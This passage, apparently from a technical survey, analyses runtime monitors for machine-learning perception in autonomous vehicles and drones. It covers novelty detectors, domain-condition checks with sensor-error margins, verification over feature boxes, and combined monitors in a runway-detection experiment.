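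| Added condition | Cai and Koutsoukos | Ramakrishna and colleagues | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2.3% | 2.8% | 98.1% |
| Snow | 0% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Night | 1.8% | 71.9% | 94.6% |

A random alarm on 10% of windows would have caught about 10% of each condition. The detector by Cai and Koutsoukos did worse than that in all three cases, although it had detected rain almost perfectly in its designers' own simulation. Researchers who test a rival's method may not get its best performance, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The results in the second column are harder to dismiss, because a single detector caught nearly all the snow and almost none of the fog.

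More training data would not close the gap, because familiar images contain no information about which departures will occur. Suppose that 90% of familiar images are of medium brightness, 5% are very dark and 5% are very bright, and that the operator tolerates a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose also that every out-of-domain image is very dark in one city and very bright in another. An ideal detector for either city would catch every departure without exceeding the permitted rate. But the familiar images are the same in both cities, so a developer who has only those images will build the same detector for both. If it raises an alarm on a share r of the very dark images, it can do so on at most 1 − r of the very bright ones. It therefore catches no more than half of the departures in at least one city, even if the developer has unlimited familiar images.

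A detector can guarantee less when the departures could take more forms. If familiar images fall into twenty equally common kinds, and the departures all resemble one unknown kind among them, no detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can guarantee catching more than 5% of the departures. Raising an alarm at random on 5% of images does equally well. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* proves a more general impossibility result of this sort. Guaranteeing a detection rate therefore requires an assumption about what the departures are like.

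Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion from safety engineering in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. They use the example of a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. Developers can photograph a representative sample of German stop signs and estimate how often the component fails on them. They can't do this for inputs outside that scope, such as French streets or future redesigns of the sign, because nobody knows in what proportions the vehicle will encounter them. Developers can therefore measure a detector's false-alarm rate and compare detectors on chosen datasets, but they can't measure an absolute detection rate.

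Collecting enough test images is easier than making them representative. If a detector caught all of 299 images from outside the domain, its developers could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of departures, but only if those images were a random sample of the departures the vehicle will actually meet. Kläs and colleagues recommend novelty detectors as a last line of defence that may catch problems the developers overlooked, but they consider it questionable to give such a detector a number in a quantitative safety argument. They are more confident about a check of the vehicle's satellite position, whose effect developers can estimate.

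### Setting a threshold for an unknown threat

Published comparisons often avoid the problem by reporting the AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold, but a detector in a vehicle needs one. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of threshold depends on knowing the threat in advance. They combined three image datasets, two networks and four scores into 24 monitors, and exposed each monitor to nine threats. Three threats consisted of new categories, three of corruptions such as blur, and three of adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Each monitor had to reject its network's errors, whether or not the input was novel.

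Dang and colleagues chose each threshold in four ways: using familiar images alone, familiar images plus examples of the threat to be tested, familiar images plus examples of the eight other threats, and all of these together. They then measured performance on separate images.

Thresholds worked best when they were chosen using familiar images and examples of the threat the detector would later face. Examples of the other eight threats were not an adequate substitute. For a developer who does not know the threat, it was better to use familiar images alone, with a threshold that balances the share of errors caught against the share of correct outputs accepted. When examples of the other eight threats were already included, adding examples of the right one made no significant difference, because they made up too little of the total to change the threshold.

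Dang and colleagues traced one such failure. The eight threats ranged from heavy changes that the network still handled correctly to invisible ones that made it fail, so the scores of both correct and incorrect outputs varied widely. A good threshold existed for the threat under test, but the threshold chosen from the mixture was too low or too high, depending on the measure used to choose it. They concluded that earlier evaluations may not represent real conditions if researchers tuned their monitors on part of the same data they later tested on. They suggested that narrower groups of related threats might generalise better, but did not test this.

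### Errors on familiar inputs

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known labels of their test data. It rejected every image from the datasets designated as novel and accepted every image from the ordinary test set. They then counted how many of the network's errors it caught in 54 scenarios, which combined 27 novel datasets with two networks.

Novel categories should be the easiest case. A network can't give a correct answer for a category it doesn't have, so every rejection was justified. But across the 18 scenarios with novel categories, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. All the missed errors were wrong answers on ordinary test images. The detector caught an even smaller share in the scenarios with corruptions and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

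These figures depend on how many novel images the researchers include in the test. Suppose a network misclassifies 6.3% of familiar images, as the one in the brightness experiment did, and the test has equal numbers of familiar and novel images. For every 1,000 of each, the network makes 63 errors on the familiar images and 1,000 on the novel ones, so a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. Dang and colleagues report 73% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, and the same calculation there gives 79%.

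On the road, novel inputs are much rarer than in these tests. If a share q of inputs is novel and the model fails on all of them, while it also fails on a share e of familiar inputs, a perfect detector catches

q / (q + (1 − q)e)

of all errors. Let q be 1% and e be 5%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are novel and all fail. Of the 9,900 familiar ones, 495 fail. The detector catches 100 of 595 errors, or about 17%. The share of inputs with an undetected error falls only from 5.95% to 4.95%.

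If the model failed on only 0.1% of familiar inputs, the detector would catch 91% of the errors. Novelty detection is therefore most valuable for a model that is already very reliable on familiar data, but many models are not. In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues put the best accuracy on ImageNet's test images at close to 91%. If e were 9% and the share of novel inputs stayed the same, a perfect detector would catch about 10% of the errors.

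A developer can't use a novelty benchmark to find the best error detector. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, the results for detecting novel inputs differed from those for detecting errors. For example, a monitor called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of novel inputs.

A detector could also test how well the model performs its task. Guérin and colleagues mention that a definition of novelty based on accuracy could be used to detect a drop in performance over time. The taxi could estimate the distance to a parked car from the camera image, then check the estimate as it drives past. Suppose the developers had established that at most 2% of these estimates are wrong by more than half a metre inside the domain. If that were still true, the probability that 12 or more of 200 later checks, each from a different drive, would exceed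 that error is below one in a thousand. An alarm raised after 12 such errors would therefore be good evidence that something had changed that made the model perform worse. A parade float that the model handled well would not contribute to the alarm.

But this alarm comes only after a dozen large errors, and it doesn't show whether the model's next output is right. It also requires a later measurement of the true answer, which the taxi may never get for a pedestrian the model failed to notice.

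### Proofs over a set of features

One kind of novelty detector does support a non-probabilistic guarantee for each individual input. The simplest version is the range monitor that Cheng and colleagues describe, which raises an alarm when any neuron in a chosen layer leaves its recorded range. Together, the ranges form a box B of feature vectors. The network's output for an input x is g(e(x)), where e(x) is the feature vector at the monitored layer and g is the rest of the network. The verification program proves that g(v) is acceptable for every v in B, so the output for x must be acceptable whenever e(x) is in B. In contract terms, the proof assumes that the features are in B, and the monitor checks that assumption for each frame.

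A network with two features is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its last layer estimates the angle of the lane ahead, in degrees, as

y = 3v₁ − 2v₂ + 1

and the controller needs this estimate to stay between −10 and 10. On the recorded images, v₁ ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 and v₂ from 0.1 to 2.9. With a margin of 0.1, the box is 0 ≤ v₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ v₂ ≤ 3. The estimate is largest when v₁ is 2 and v₂ is 0, which gives 7, and smallest when v₁ is 0 and v₂ is 3, which gives −5. The property therefore holds for the whole box. An image with features (1.5, 2) passes the monitor, and its output is 1.5 degrees. An image with features (2.5, 1) causes an alarm. Its output of 6.5 degrees would have been acceptable too, but the proof does not cover it.

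A box can include combinations of feature values that never occurred in the recordings. If v₁ and v₂ always rose and fell together, for example, no image came near the corner where v₁ is 2 and v₂ is 0. If the controller needs a stricter limit of 6 degrees, that empty corner makes the proof fail. The developers can exclude it by adding the condition that v₁ and v₂ differ by at most 1. Over the resulting polyhedron, the output ranges only from −1 to 5, so the proof succeeds. The monitor must then check the added condition too. Cheng and colleagues also describe sorting the features into clusters and drawing a separate box around each, in which case the proof has to succeed for every box.

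The verification program has to work with exactly the set that the monitor accepts, so some changes that make a monitor more practical would invalidate the proof. Some monitors raise an alarm only when several neurons leave their ranges, which reduces false alarms. If the two-feature monitor tolerated one violation, it would accept an image with features (20, 1), for which the estimated angle is 59 degrees. Other monitors record only which neurons are active (above zero). If the monitor records only that v₁ and v₂ are both positive, y has no limit.

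Even a valid proof does not cover the operational design domain. The perception contract in the taxi's safety argument requires the error to be at most ε whenever the situation w is in the domain D. The box proof guarantees that the output stays within certain limits whenever the features are in B, but nobody has shown that every situation in D produces features in B. The parade float may fall outside the box, and then the proof does not apply, even though the taxi's approval includes that situation. A street one block beyond the district boundary may produce features well inside the box. The output limits hold there too, so passing the monitor is no evidence that the taxi is in its district.

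The guarantees also differ. An estimated lane angle of 5 degrees satisfies the limits even if the lane bends 8 degrees the other way. The verification program cannot detect this error because the formula for y does not include the true angle. If feature collapse gave a left-hand and a right-hand bend the same features, no analysis of the later layers could make both estimates correct.

The features limit how well the box can detect errors. In their 54 scenarios, Guérin and colleagues tested a simple form of Outside-the-Box that uses the smallest box around the training features. It caught 75% of the network's errors on average, and 68% of its alarms were justified. Leaving out the training images that the network misclassified tightened the boxes and raised the share of errors caught to 77%.

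The developers can at least estimate how often the proof will apply, using the ranking argument behind the conformal p-value. If a new image is exchangeable with n recorded ones, the probability that a given feature is lower or higher than every recorded value is at most 2/(n + 1). For d features, the probability that at least one falls outside its recorded range is at most 2d/(n + 1). With two features and 999 images, the bound is 0.4%. With 512 features, it exceeds 1 for 999 images but is about 0.1% for a million. This requires the million images to be exchangeable with the new one, which consecutive frames from a few long drives are not.

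## What can a monitor of domain conditions certify?

A domain monitor has a check for each stated condition of the operational design domain. For example, a satellite receiver and a map can establish that a driverless taxi is inside its operating district, which a novelty detector cannot do. What the monitor can certify depends on whether instruments can measure the conditions and on what engineers know about the errors of those instruments.

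### From a condition to a check

To check a domain condition, engineers express it as a predicate, a true-or-false test on a measurable quantity. They then choose an instrument, work out how far its reading can be from the true value, and set the accepted range to allow for that error.

What the monitor certifies depends on how the predicate is written. The taxi's "daylight" condition could be written as "the sun is above the horizon", which a computer can check from the time and the taxi's position. The monitor would then certify only the sun's height, and the predicate would stay true even if a thunderstorm darkened the street at noon. A light meter would detect that darkness, but it would also classify every underpass as night.

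The allowance for error is simple when the error has a hard limit. Suppose a drone's height h must lie between 20 and 50 metres, and the reading m is never more than 2 metres off. The monitor accepts only readings from 22 to 48 metres. A reading of at least 22 means that the true height is at least 20, and a reading of at most 48 means that it is at most 50. For a permitted range from a to b and a maximum error ε, the rule is

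a + ε ≤ m ≤ b − ε  implies  a ≤ h ≤ b

As long as the limit on the error holds, the monitor never misses a departure, but it can raise false alarms near the edges of the domain. At a true height of 21 metres the reading can be anything from 19 to 23, so the monitor may reject a permitted situation. It is certain to accept only true heights between 24 and 46 metres. With a maximum error of 5 metres, that range shrinks to between 30 and 40 metres, and with a maximum error above 15 metres the monitor can't accept any reading.

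Delay also requires a wider margin. If the reading is half a second old and the drone can climb or sink at 3 metres per second, the height may have changed by up to 1.5 metres since the measurement. The margin then has to be 3.5 metres, and the accepted readings run from 23.5 to 46.5 metres.

The domain monitor accepts a situation only if every check accepts it. For the German Aerospace Center's drone from the first section, the checks could look like this, with error limits invented for the example:

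| Condition | Source of the reading | Maximum error | Accepted readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height 20 to 50 m | Satellite height minus terrain map | 2 m | 22 to 48 m |
| Speed up to 10 m/s | Velocity estimate | 0.5 m/s | Up to 9.5 m/s |
| Camera angle −10° to +10° | Attitude of the aircraft | 1° | −9° to +9° |
| Inside the geofence | Satellite position | 3 m | At least 3 m inside |

A geofence is a boundary on a map that the aircraft must not cross.

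Adding checks to a monitor can increase its false alarms but not its misses. If each of four checks raises a false alarm on 1% of permitted situations, the combined monitor does so on up to 4%. A departure from the domain breaks at least one condition, and the combined monitor misses it only if the check for that condition also misses it, so the combined miss rate for that departure is no higher than that check's.

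### Errors without a hard limit

Many instruments have no guaranteed maximum error. Suppose instead that the error in height follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. A drone at 20 metres or below can pass the check only if the reading is at least 2 metres too high, which has a probability of about 2.3%. The same holds at the upper limit. With a margin of k standard deviations, the miss rate for a single reading is at most

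1 − Φ(k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To lower it to one in a million, the margin has to be about 4.75 metres, which leaves accepted readings from 24.75 to 45.25.

This figure is the probability that the monitor accepts a reading when the drone is outside its limits. An operator may care more about the probability that the drone is outside its limits when the monitor has accepted a reading. That probability depends on how often departures happen. If 1% of readings come from outside the limits and the monitor accepts 90% of those from inside, at most about one accepted reading in 3,900 comes from outside. If half of all readings come from outside, the maximum rises to about one in 40.

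Taking more readings helps only if their errors differ. Satellite positioning errors tend to drift slowly, so a receiver that is 3 metres off now will probably be 3 metres off a second later. Checks that share an instrument have a similar problem. The drone's height and its position inside the geofence both come from satellite data, so one faulty receiver could make both checks wrong at once. The normal distribution is also an assumption. Signals that bounce off buildings can produce larger errors than it predicts, and a few thousand test readings are too few to support a miss rate of one in a million.

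### The air-taxi flights

Torens and colleagues demonstrate such a monitor on a real drone that stands in for an air taxi. A compact object detector draws a box around each person in camera images of the landing site, processing up to 15 images a second on the onboard computer. The domain monitor instead uses position, speed and attitude data from a flight controller. It checks height, speed, camera angle and geofence separately, using RTLola, a framework for monitoring data streams. Another monitor computes brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges from the camera image. A "safety switch" marks the detector's boxes as trustworthy only if both monitors accept.

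Satellite receivers give height relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the software subtracts the ground elevation stored in a terrain map. The margin must therefore cover errors in both the map and the receiver. The software calculates the camera angle from the aircraft's attitude, which works only if it has the correct mounting angle. If the mount bends, the camera can point the wrong way while the check still passes.

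In October 2022 the team flew the same waypoints twelve times at an airport near Cochstedt in Germany, varying one or two parameters at a time and using mannequins in place of people. Five flights were at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down. Others went as low as 10 metres or as high as 80, reached 15 metres per second, or had the camera tilted by 45 degrees. Judged by these settings, six of the twelve flights broke at least one limit of the network's domain.

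The flights produced 6,993 images. Torens and colleagues labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects to detect. They counted a detection as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the height, speed and angle limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

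Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that it finds. Across all the images, the detector found about 350 of the 684 objects and drew about 120 false boxes. Since overall recall is an average of recall inside and outside the limits, recall outside must have been below 0.51.

The limits clearly separate conditions in which this network works well from those in which it works badly. But the excluded flights were mostly far outside the limits, at twice the camera height or with a steep tilt, so the comparison provides little evidence about what happens at 52 metres. The comparison also uses images that the team sorted after the flights. It does not measure the miss rate of the monitor itself, which would require an independent measurement of the height and speed.

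The monitor compares each reading with a plain limit, and Torens and colleagues report no margin for sensor error. They flew one of the flights at 20 metres, exactly on the lower limit, except for a final leg at 30 metres. Without a margin, small errors at 20 metres could push the reading back and forth across the limit and keep changing the verdict. A monitor with the 2-metre margin would have raised an alarm during nearly all of the flight at 20 metres. Engineers can reduce the switching by requiring a slightly higher reading to resume acceptance than to continue it, for instance 23 metres instead of 22. Torens and colleagues also point out that it is an open question whether the system may use the network again at all after leaving its domain.

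The team did not connect the monitor to the autopilot. In their design, a warning light signals to the pilot that the domain conditions no longer hold, a counter shows how many images the monitor has recently filtered out, and the pilot decides whether to abort. The flights therefore tested the image filtering but not whether it prevents a dangerous landing.

### What the four checks leave out

The aircraft's operating conditions included daylight and good weather, but none of the four checks measures either. The team met these conditions by choosing when to fly. That is legitimate for an hour-long test, but an air taxi in daily service would need another way to detect approaching rain.

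A check can also measure a proxy for what matters to the network. Torens and colleagues kept the geofence small so that the background would be consistent, because grass, trees, cars and houses make detection harder. But the geofence check certifies only the drone's position. If snow covers the concrete or somebody parks a lorry on it, the background is new, but no check fails because the position is still permitted and nobody listed a condition on the background. In the taxi example, the snowstorm at noon passes every check for the same reason.

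In the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Height, speed and angle stayed within their limits, at 40 metres, 5 metres per second and a vertical view. The blur showed up in only one image statistic, the edge value, which never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar with and without the tape. A developer could add "the lens is clean" to the list of conditions, but would need a way to measure it.

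The network can be wrong even when every listed condition holds. Within the limits, it missed 13% of the mannequins. Some of these misses may have been boxes in roughly the right place with too little overlap to count as detections, which would still have warned a pilot. The rest are perception errors in situations that the domain monitor correctly accepts.

### When a learned model estimates the condition

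A clock or a satellite receiver cannot detect fog, wet leaves on the road or faded lane markings. Developers may use a camera and a learned classifier for these conditions, but the classifier has its own training distribution. A fog classifier trained on photographs of country roads at noon may fail on fog lit by street lamps. It may then be wrong for the same reason as the network it monitors, and a dirty lens on a shared camera can hide fog from the classifier and a pedestrian from the network. The margin rule does not apply either, because a label such as "clear" has no error in metres to subtract. Engineers have only the rate of wrong labels on some set of test images.

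Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, appeal to developers because they can recognise a new condition from a written description. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four such models without extra training. The researchers collected ten photographs for each of 232 concepts from a driving domain, including signs, road markings and twelve weather conditions. Each photograph had one label, its predominant concept, and a model's score was the share of photographs for which it named that concept.

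| Model | Recall, all concepts | Recall, weather |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

If the approval excludes a condition that the model recognises 73% of the time, the monitor misses 27% of such departures. Ünal and colleagues, several of whom work at Volkswagen, consider this insufficient for a stand-alone sensor in a vehicle. They recommend the models for work such as auditing a route before anybody drives it, where a person can correct mistakes. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The ranking on weather is uncertain because, with only 120 photographs, the difference between 0.72 and 0.77 amounts to six of them.

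Recognising conditions on the road could be harder than in this test, because Ünal and colleagues chose photographs that show the concept unambiguously, mostly in daytime. A monitor has to recognise fog as it begins to form. They also used GPT-4o and the same photographs to choose the prompt's wording, so GPT-4o's score may be a little too high. Each image has only one label, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. On Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street images with fuller labels and coarser categories, GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled elements, and 82% of its detections were correct. Gemini found 98%, and 71% of its detections were correct. Ünal and colleagues note that a false detection can itself create a hazard by making a vehicle stop or hand over control in dense traffic.

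GPT-4o's score depended heavily on the prompt. With a plain list of all 232 concepts, it scored 0.40. Splitting the task among five specialised prompts raised this to 0.59. Adding step-by-step instructions raised it to 0.73, but this version used more than 24,000 tokens of prompt text per image. A prompt that first asked for the street type and then allowed only concepts that fit it scored 0.22, because a mistake about the street type carried over into everything that followed. The same problem can arise in a domain monitor when one estimated condition determines which others it checks.

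*VLM-CASE* (2026) describes a driving system that gives a vision-language model a narrower task. The model classifies the road as dry, wet or snowy, the weather as clear, heavy rain or dense fog, and the time as day or night, and rates the artificial lighting. The system uses these labels to set its assumptions about tyre grip and how far ahead it can see. *VLM-CASE* uses categories because such models are less reliable at predicting precise numbers. Categories suit a domain defined in the same terms, but a condition such as "visibility of at least 200 metres" needs a number. An instrument that measures how strongly the air scatters light would provide one, with an error that engineers can include in a margin.

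### Domains learned from simulation

Developers can use a simulator to find the conditions in which a system is safe, instead of asking people to list them. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) did this in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller uses the estimate to steer.

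They wrote a program that generates random situations, with times from 6 am to 6 pm, various clouds, rain in a third of cases, and starting positions up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline. The requirement was to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline within ten seconds and stay there. They ran 500 simulations and labelled a time step safe if the requirement held in at least eight of the ten steps that followed a five-step look-ahead. An algorithm then built a decision tree, a series of simple questions, that predicts this label from quantities available during operation.

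Torfah and colleagues advise against giving such a monitor the camera images or the network's output, since those are the data in doubt. Their first decision tree used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors. But the aircraft still drifted off near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway, where black skid marks covered the centreline. The tree could not detect these marks from the time or weather. After the researchers added a skid-mark indicator and a memory of ten time steps, the new tree raised an alarm on long stretches of skid marks, and a safe controller brought the aircraft back.

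They illustrate the improvement with example runs and give no miss rate for either tree. A real aircraft would also need a source for the skid-mark indicator. A map of the runway might work, but a camera with another learned detector would have the same problem as the fog classifier.

*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, a later paper on the same approach, defines the domain as the conditions under which using the learned components does not endanger the system's safety. This learned domain can differ from a declared domain, which is the set of conditions somebody has permitted. If a regulator permitted taxiing at any hour of daylight, clear afternoons would be inside the declared domain but outside the learned one. Earlier work on TaxiNet removed the network's weakness on such afternoons by retraining it on them. Such retraining would enlarge the learned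 domain without changing what the regulator permits. Conversely, simulating the taxi's driving would not reveal its district boundary, because the taxi drives equally safely one block further on.

The learned domain is therefore closer to the model scope, but it depends on the whole system, including the controller, so a wrong output does no harm if the aircraft stays near the centreline. Developers might use a learned domain to improve a declared one, for example by asking the regulator to exclude clear afternoons until they have retrained the network.

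The guarantee is statistical. Learning theory calls a monitor "probably approximately correct" if, with high probability over the training sample, it is wrong on only a small share of new cases from the same distribution. Suppose developers choose among a million possible trees and find one that makes no error on n independent training cases. With 95% confidence, its error rate is then at most

(ln 1,000,000 + ln 20) / n

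which is about 3.4% for 500 cases and 1% for about 1,680. The time steps within one simulation resemble each other, so 500 simulations are worth far fewer independent cases than they have time steps. The cases also come from the simulator. If the program that draws the situations never includes a wet runway at sunset, the guarantee says almost nothing about one.

Torfah and colleagues gave more weight to missed departures than to false alarms when they built the tree. But they warn against a monitor that never misses a departure, because it would raise so many alarms that people would stop paying attention. A hard guarantee like the one the 2-metre margin provides is practical only when the error is small compared with the permitted range.

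### Conditions on the image itself

Because the network receives only pixels, and not the height or weather that domain limits describe, some engineers extend the layer-by-layer refinement in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* to the image itself. Dario and colleagues describe how Cappi and co-authors did this for vision-based landing, by projecting the aircraft's permitted positions and angles into the image to set limits on the runway's shape. The method also names the visual features a person would use to recognise a runway.

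A simple camera model shows how the projection works. An object of width W at distance d appears

w = F · W / d

pixels wide, where F is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide appears about 16 pixels wide at 3 nautical miles and about 607 at 0.08 nautical miles. These are the distance limits in the landing cone that Dario and colleagues used. The condition on the distance thus becomes a condition on the image, that the runway be between 16 and 607 pixels wide.

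The two conditions agree for that runway but not for others. A runway 60 metres wide also appears 16 pixels wide at 4 nautical miles. The image condition accepts it, although the aircraft is a mile outside its distance limit. If the network's accuracy depends mainly on how many pixels the runway covers, the image condition is the better guide to its performance. If the distance limit exists because of air traffic rules, it is still the one to check. Dario and colleagues warn more generally that system-level limits do not always match the limits that matter for the data.

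Conditions such as a minimum brightness have a further advantage, because software can compute them exactly from the image. Situations that produce the same image also have the same image brightness, so the lower bound on errors from identical-looking situations does not apply. To check the width of the runway, the software first has to find the runway. If it uses the monitored network for this, an error in the network can make the check pass. It could instead compute the expected width from the aircraft's position and the known size of the runway, but then the check depends on the position error again.

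How developers choose the limits also matters. Torens and colleagues use the same four image statistics in two ways. They set fixed limits to exclude dark or badly blurred images, and these act as conditions of the domain. They also derive separate cut-offs from the distribution of each statistic in the training images, and these act as a novelty detector. If a developer copies the range of the training images into the specification, the domain monitor becomes a novelty detector and flags every unusual but harmless image as a departure.

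### The assumption and the error bound

In the taxi's perception contract, a domain monitor can verify the assumption that the situation is in the domain, but only for the listed conditions and within the instruments' margins. It provides no evidence for the guarantee that the perception error is at most ε when that assumption holds.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, separate these parts for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Learned components estimate the distance to both from sonar images. A verification program had shown that the vehicle neither loses the pipeline nor hits anything, under these assumptions:

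| Label | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A1 | The vehicle's true state is one of the starting states for which the verification succeeded |
| A2 | The vehicle moves as the model predicts |
| A3 | The error in the distance to an obstacle stays within a bound |
| A4 | The errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline stay within bounds |
| A5 | The detector overlooks no obstacle |
| A6 | The detector reports no obstacle that is not there |

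A1 is an assumption about the world, which is the kind a domain monitor checks, while A3 to A6 are assumptions about perception. Murky water can degrade the sonar images, so engineers might add a limit on particles in the water and a sensor to enforce it. That check would show that the water is clear, but they would still need tests to show that the distance errors stay within their bounds in clear water.

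Sometimes checking one kind of assumption depends on the other kind holding. A1 concerns the true distance to the pipeline, but the vehicle measures that distance with the learned component that A4 is about. The margin in the check of A1 is then the perception error bound. If the bound fails, the check of A1 also fails, perhaps silently. The taxi avoids this problem when checking its district boundary because its satellite receiver doesn't depend on the camera network.

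Not every assumption matters all the time. If the detector reports no obstacle, A3 and A6 are irrelevant, and if it reports one, A5 is. Following this reasoning, Ruchkin and colleagues need only part of the list at any moment:

no obstacle reported: A1 and A2 and A4 and A5

obstacle reported: A1 and A2 and A3 and A4 and A6

(The formula printed in the paper swaps A5 and A6, contrary to the paper's explanation.) Dropping the irrelevant assumptions avoids unnecessary alarms. Even a relevant assumption can fail without an accident, so an alarm means that the proof no longer applies, not that a collision is imminent.

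*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) develops the same idea. Building one monitor for everything that a proof assumes is hard, but engineers can often isolate parts that available monitors can check, then carefully combine the results. Four assumptions that each hold with probability 0.8 all hold together with probability 0.41 if they are independent. Without independence, the probability can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Murky water makes several perception errors more likely at once, so multiplying the probabilities would be unjustified.

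Ruchkin and colleagues conclude that a monitor can assess the perception bound only with some probability, because the true distance is not observable. Cheng and colleagues note that the correct answer for a camera image is unavailable during operation, and list indirect checks such as comparing sensors or looking for inconsistencies over time. A second sensor with a guaranteed maximum error can certify the bound for a single quantity. Suppose the taxi's camera estimate must be within 0.5 metres of the true distance, and a radar is never off by more than 0.2 metres. If both sensors measured the same object and their readings differ by at most 0.3 metres, the camera's error is at most 0.5 metres. The comparison can't detect a pedestrian whom both sensors miss.

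For everything else, the evidence has to come from tests inside the domain. Suppose the taxi spends 1% of its time outside the domain, where the model always exceeds the error bound, and the model also exceeds the bound in 1% of situations inside. Without a monitor, the model exceeds the bound without warning in 1.99% of all situations. A domain monitor that misses 2% of departures lowers this to about 1.01%, and nearly all the remaining failures happen while every stated condition holds.

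## What happens when both monitors guard the same system?

A domain monitor and a novelty detector use different data, so a vehicle can carry both. Dario and colleagues used both with the runway detector from the first section. They added a third monitor that examines the runway detector's features, and ran all three on the same images. Readers can calculate from the published results how often the domain monitor and the novelty detector agree.

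### The runway experiment

The perception model is YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, which the team fine-tuned on 6,410 images from inside the landing cone. The test set contains 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 other runways. An image counts as a failure if the model misses the runway or draws a box in the wrong place. The model failed on 20.2% of the images.

The monitors work in series, and an image that one of them rejects goes no further.

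- The domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the landing cone. It reads the values recorded with each image, so it has no sensor error to allow for.
- The novelty detector computes brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, the same four statistics as on the German Aerospace Center's drone. It fits a distribution to each statistic over the training images and rejects an image if any value is in the extreme tails, for instance the outer 1%.
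- The feature monitor is a version of Outside-the-Box. It takes the network's values for each detected runway, just before the output, and raises an alarm if they fall outside the boxes that enclose the values from training. The team built the boxes only from correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

The first two monitors examine an image before the model does, while the feature monitor has to wait for the model to process it.

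### Three measures of a monitor

The team scored the monitors with measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplified form that the runway experiment uses, each is a share of all test images:

- Safety gain: the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- Residual hazard: the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
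- Availability cost: the model is right and the monitor rejects the image.

It follows that

safety gain + residual hazard = the model's failure rate without a monitor

safety gain + availability cost = the share of images that the monitor rejects

The original, more general definitions compare the total safety and total progress of a mission after each output, with and without the monitor. Under these definitions, the safety gain can be negative because an alarm can reduce safety, for example if a taxi brakes hard in dense traffic. The simplified version excludes this case because it treats every rejected image as safe.

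The value of an alarm therefore depends on what the vehicle does next. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a way to design the monitor and the controller together. The controller's design specifies the largest perception error it can tolerate, and a novelty detector is used to predict when the error exceeds that limit. The paper describes such detectors as heuristics that correlate with perception faults but offer no formal guarantee.

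The original definitions also average over situations inside the operational design domain. A perfect domain monitor would never raise an alarm there, so its safety gain and availability cost would both be zero. Dario and colleagues could score their domain monitor only because the test set includes images from outside the cone, and the score depends on how many.

### Results on ordinary images

The table gives the published results as percentages of all test images. The first and last columns of figures are calculated from the other three.

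| Monitors | Rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Failure rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 20.5% | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 19.1% | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 10.6% | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain and novelty | 34.9% | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Domain and feature | 27.7% | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
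| Novelty and feature | 27.3% | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 40.8% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard falls by almost half, from 20.2% to 10.5%, mostly because the system uses the model less. A monitor that rejected 40.8% of the images at random would leave a residual hazard of about 12.0%. When the system uses the model, the output is wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% without a monitor. The feature monitor alone lowers this error rate to 18.1% while rejecting about a quarter as many images.

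The gains from two monitors nearly add up when they reject mostly different images, even if neither can detect errors. Dario and colleagues take nearly additive gains as evidence that their monitors complement each other. Their domain monitor and novelty detector gain 4.6% and 4.1% separately and 7.4% together, but two independent random monitors with the same rejection rates would gain about 4.1% and 3.9% separately and 7.2% together.

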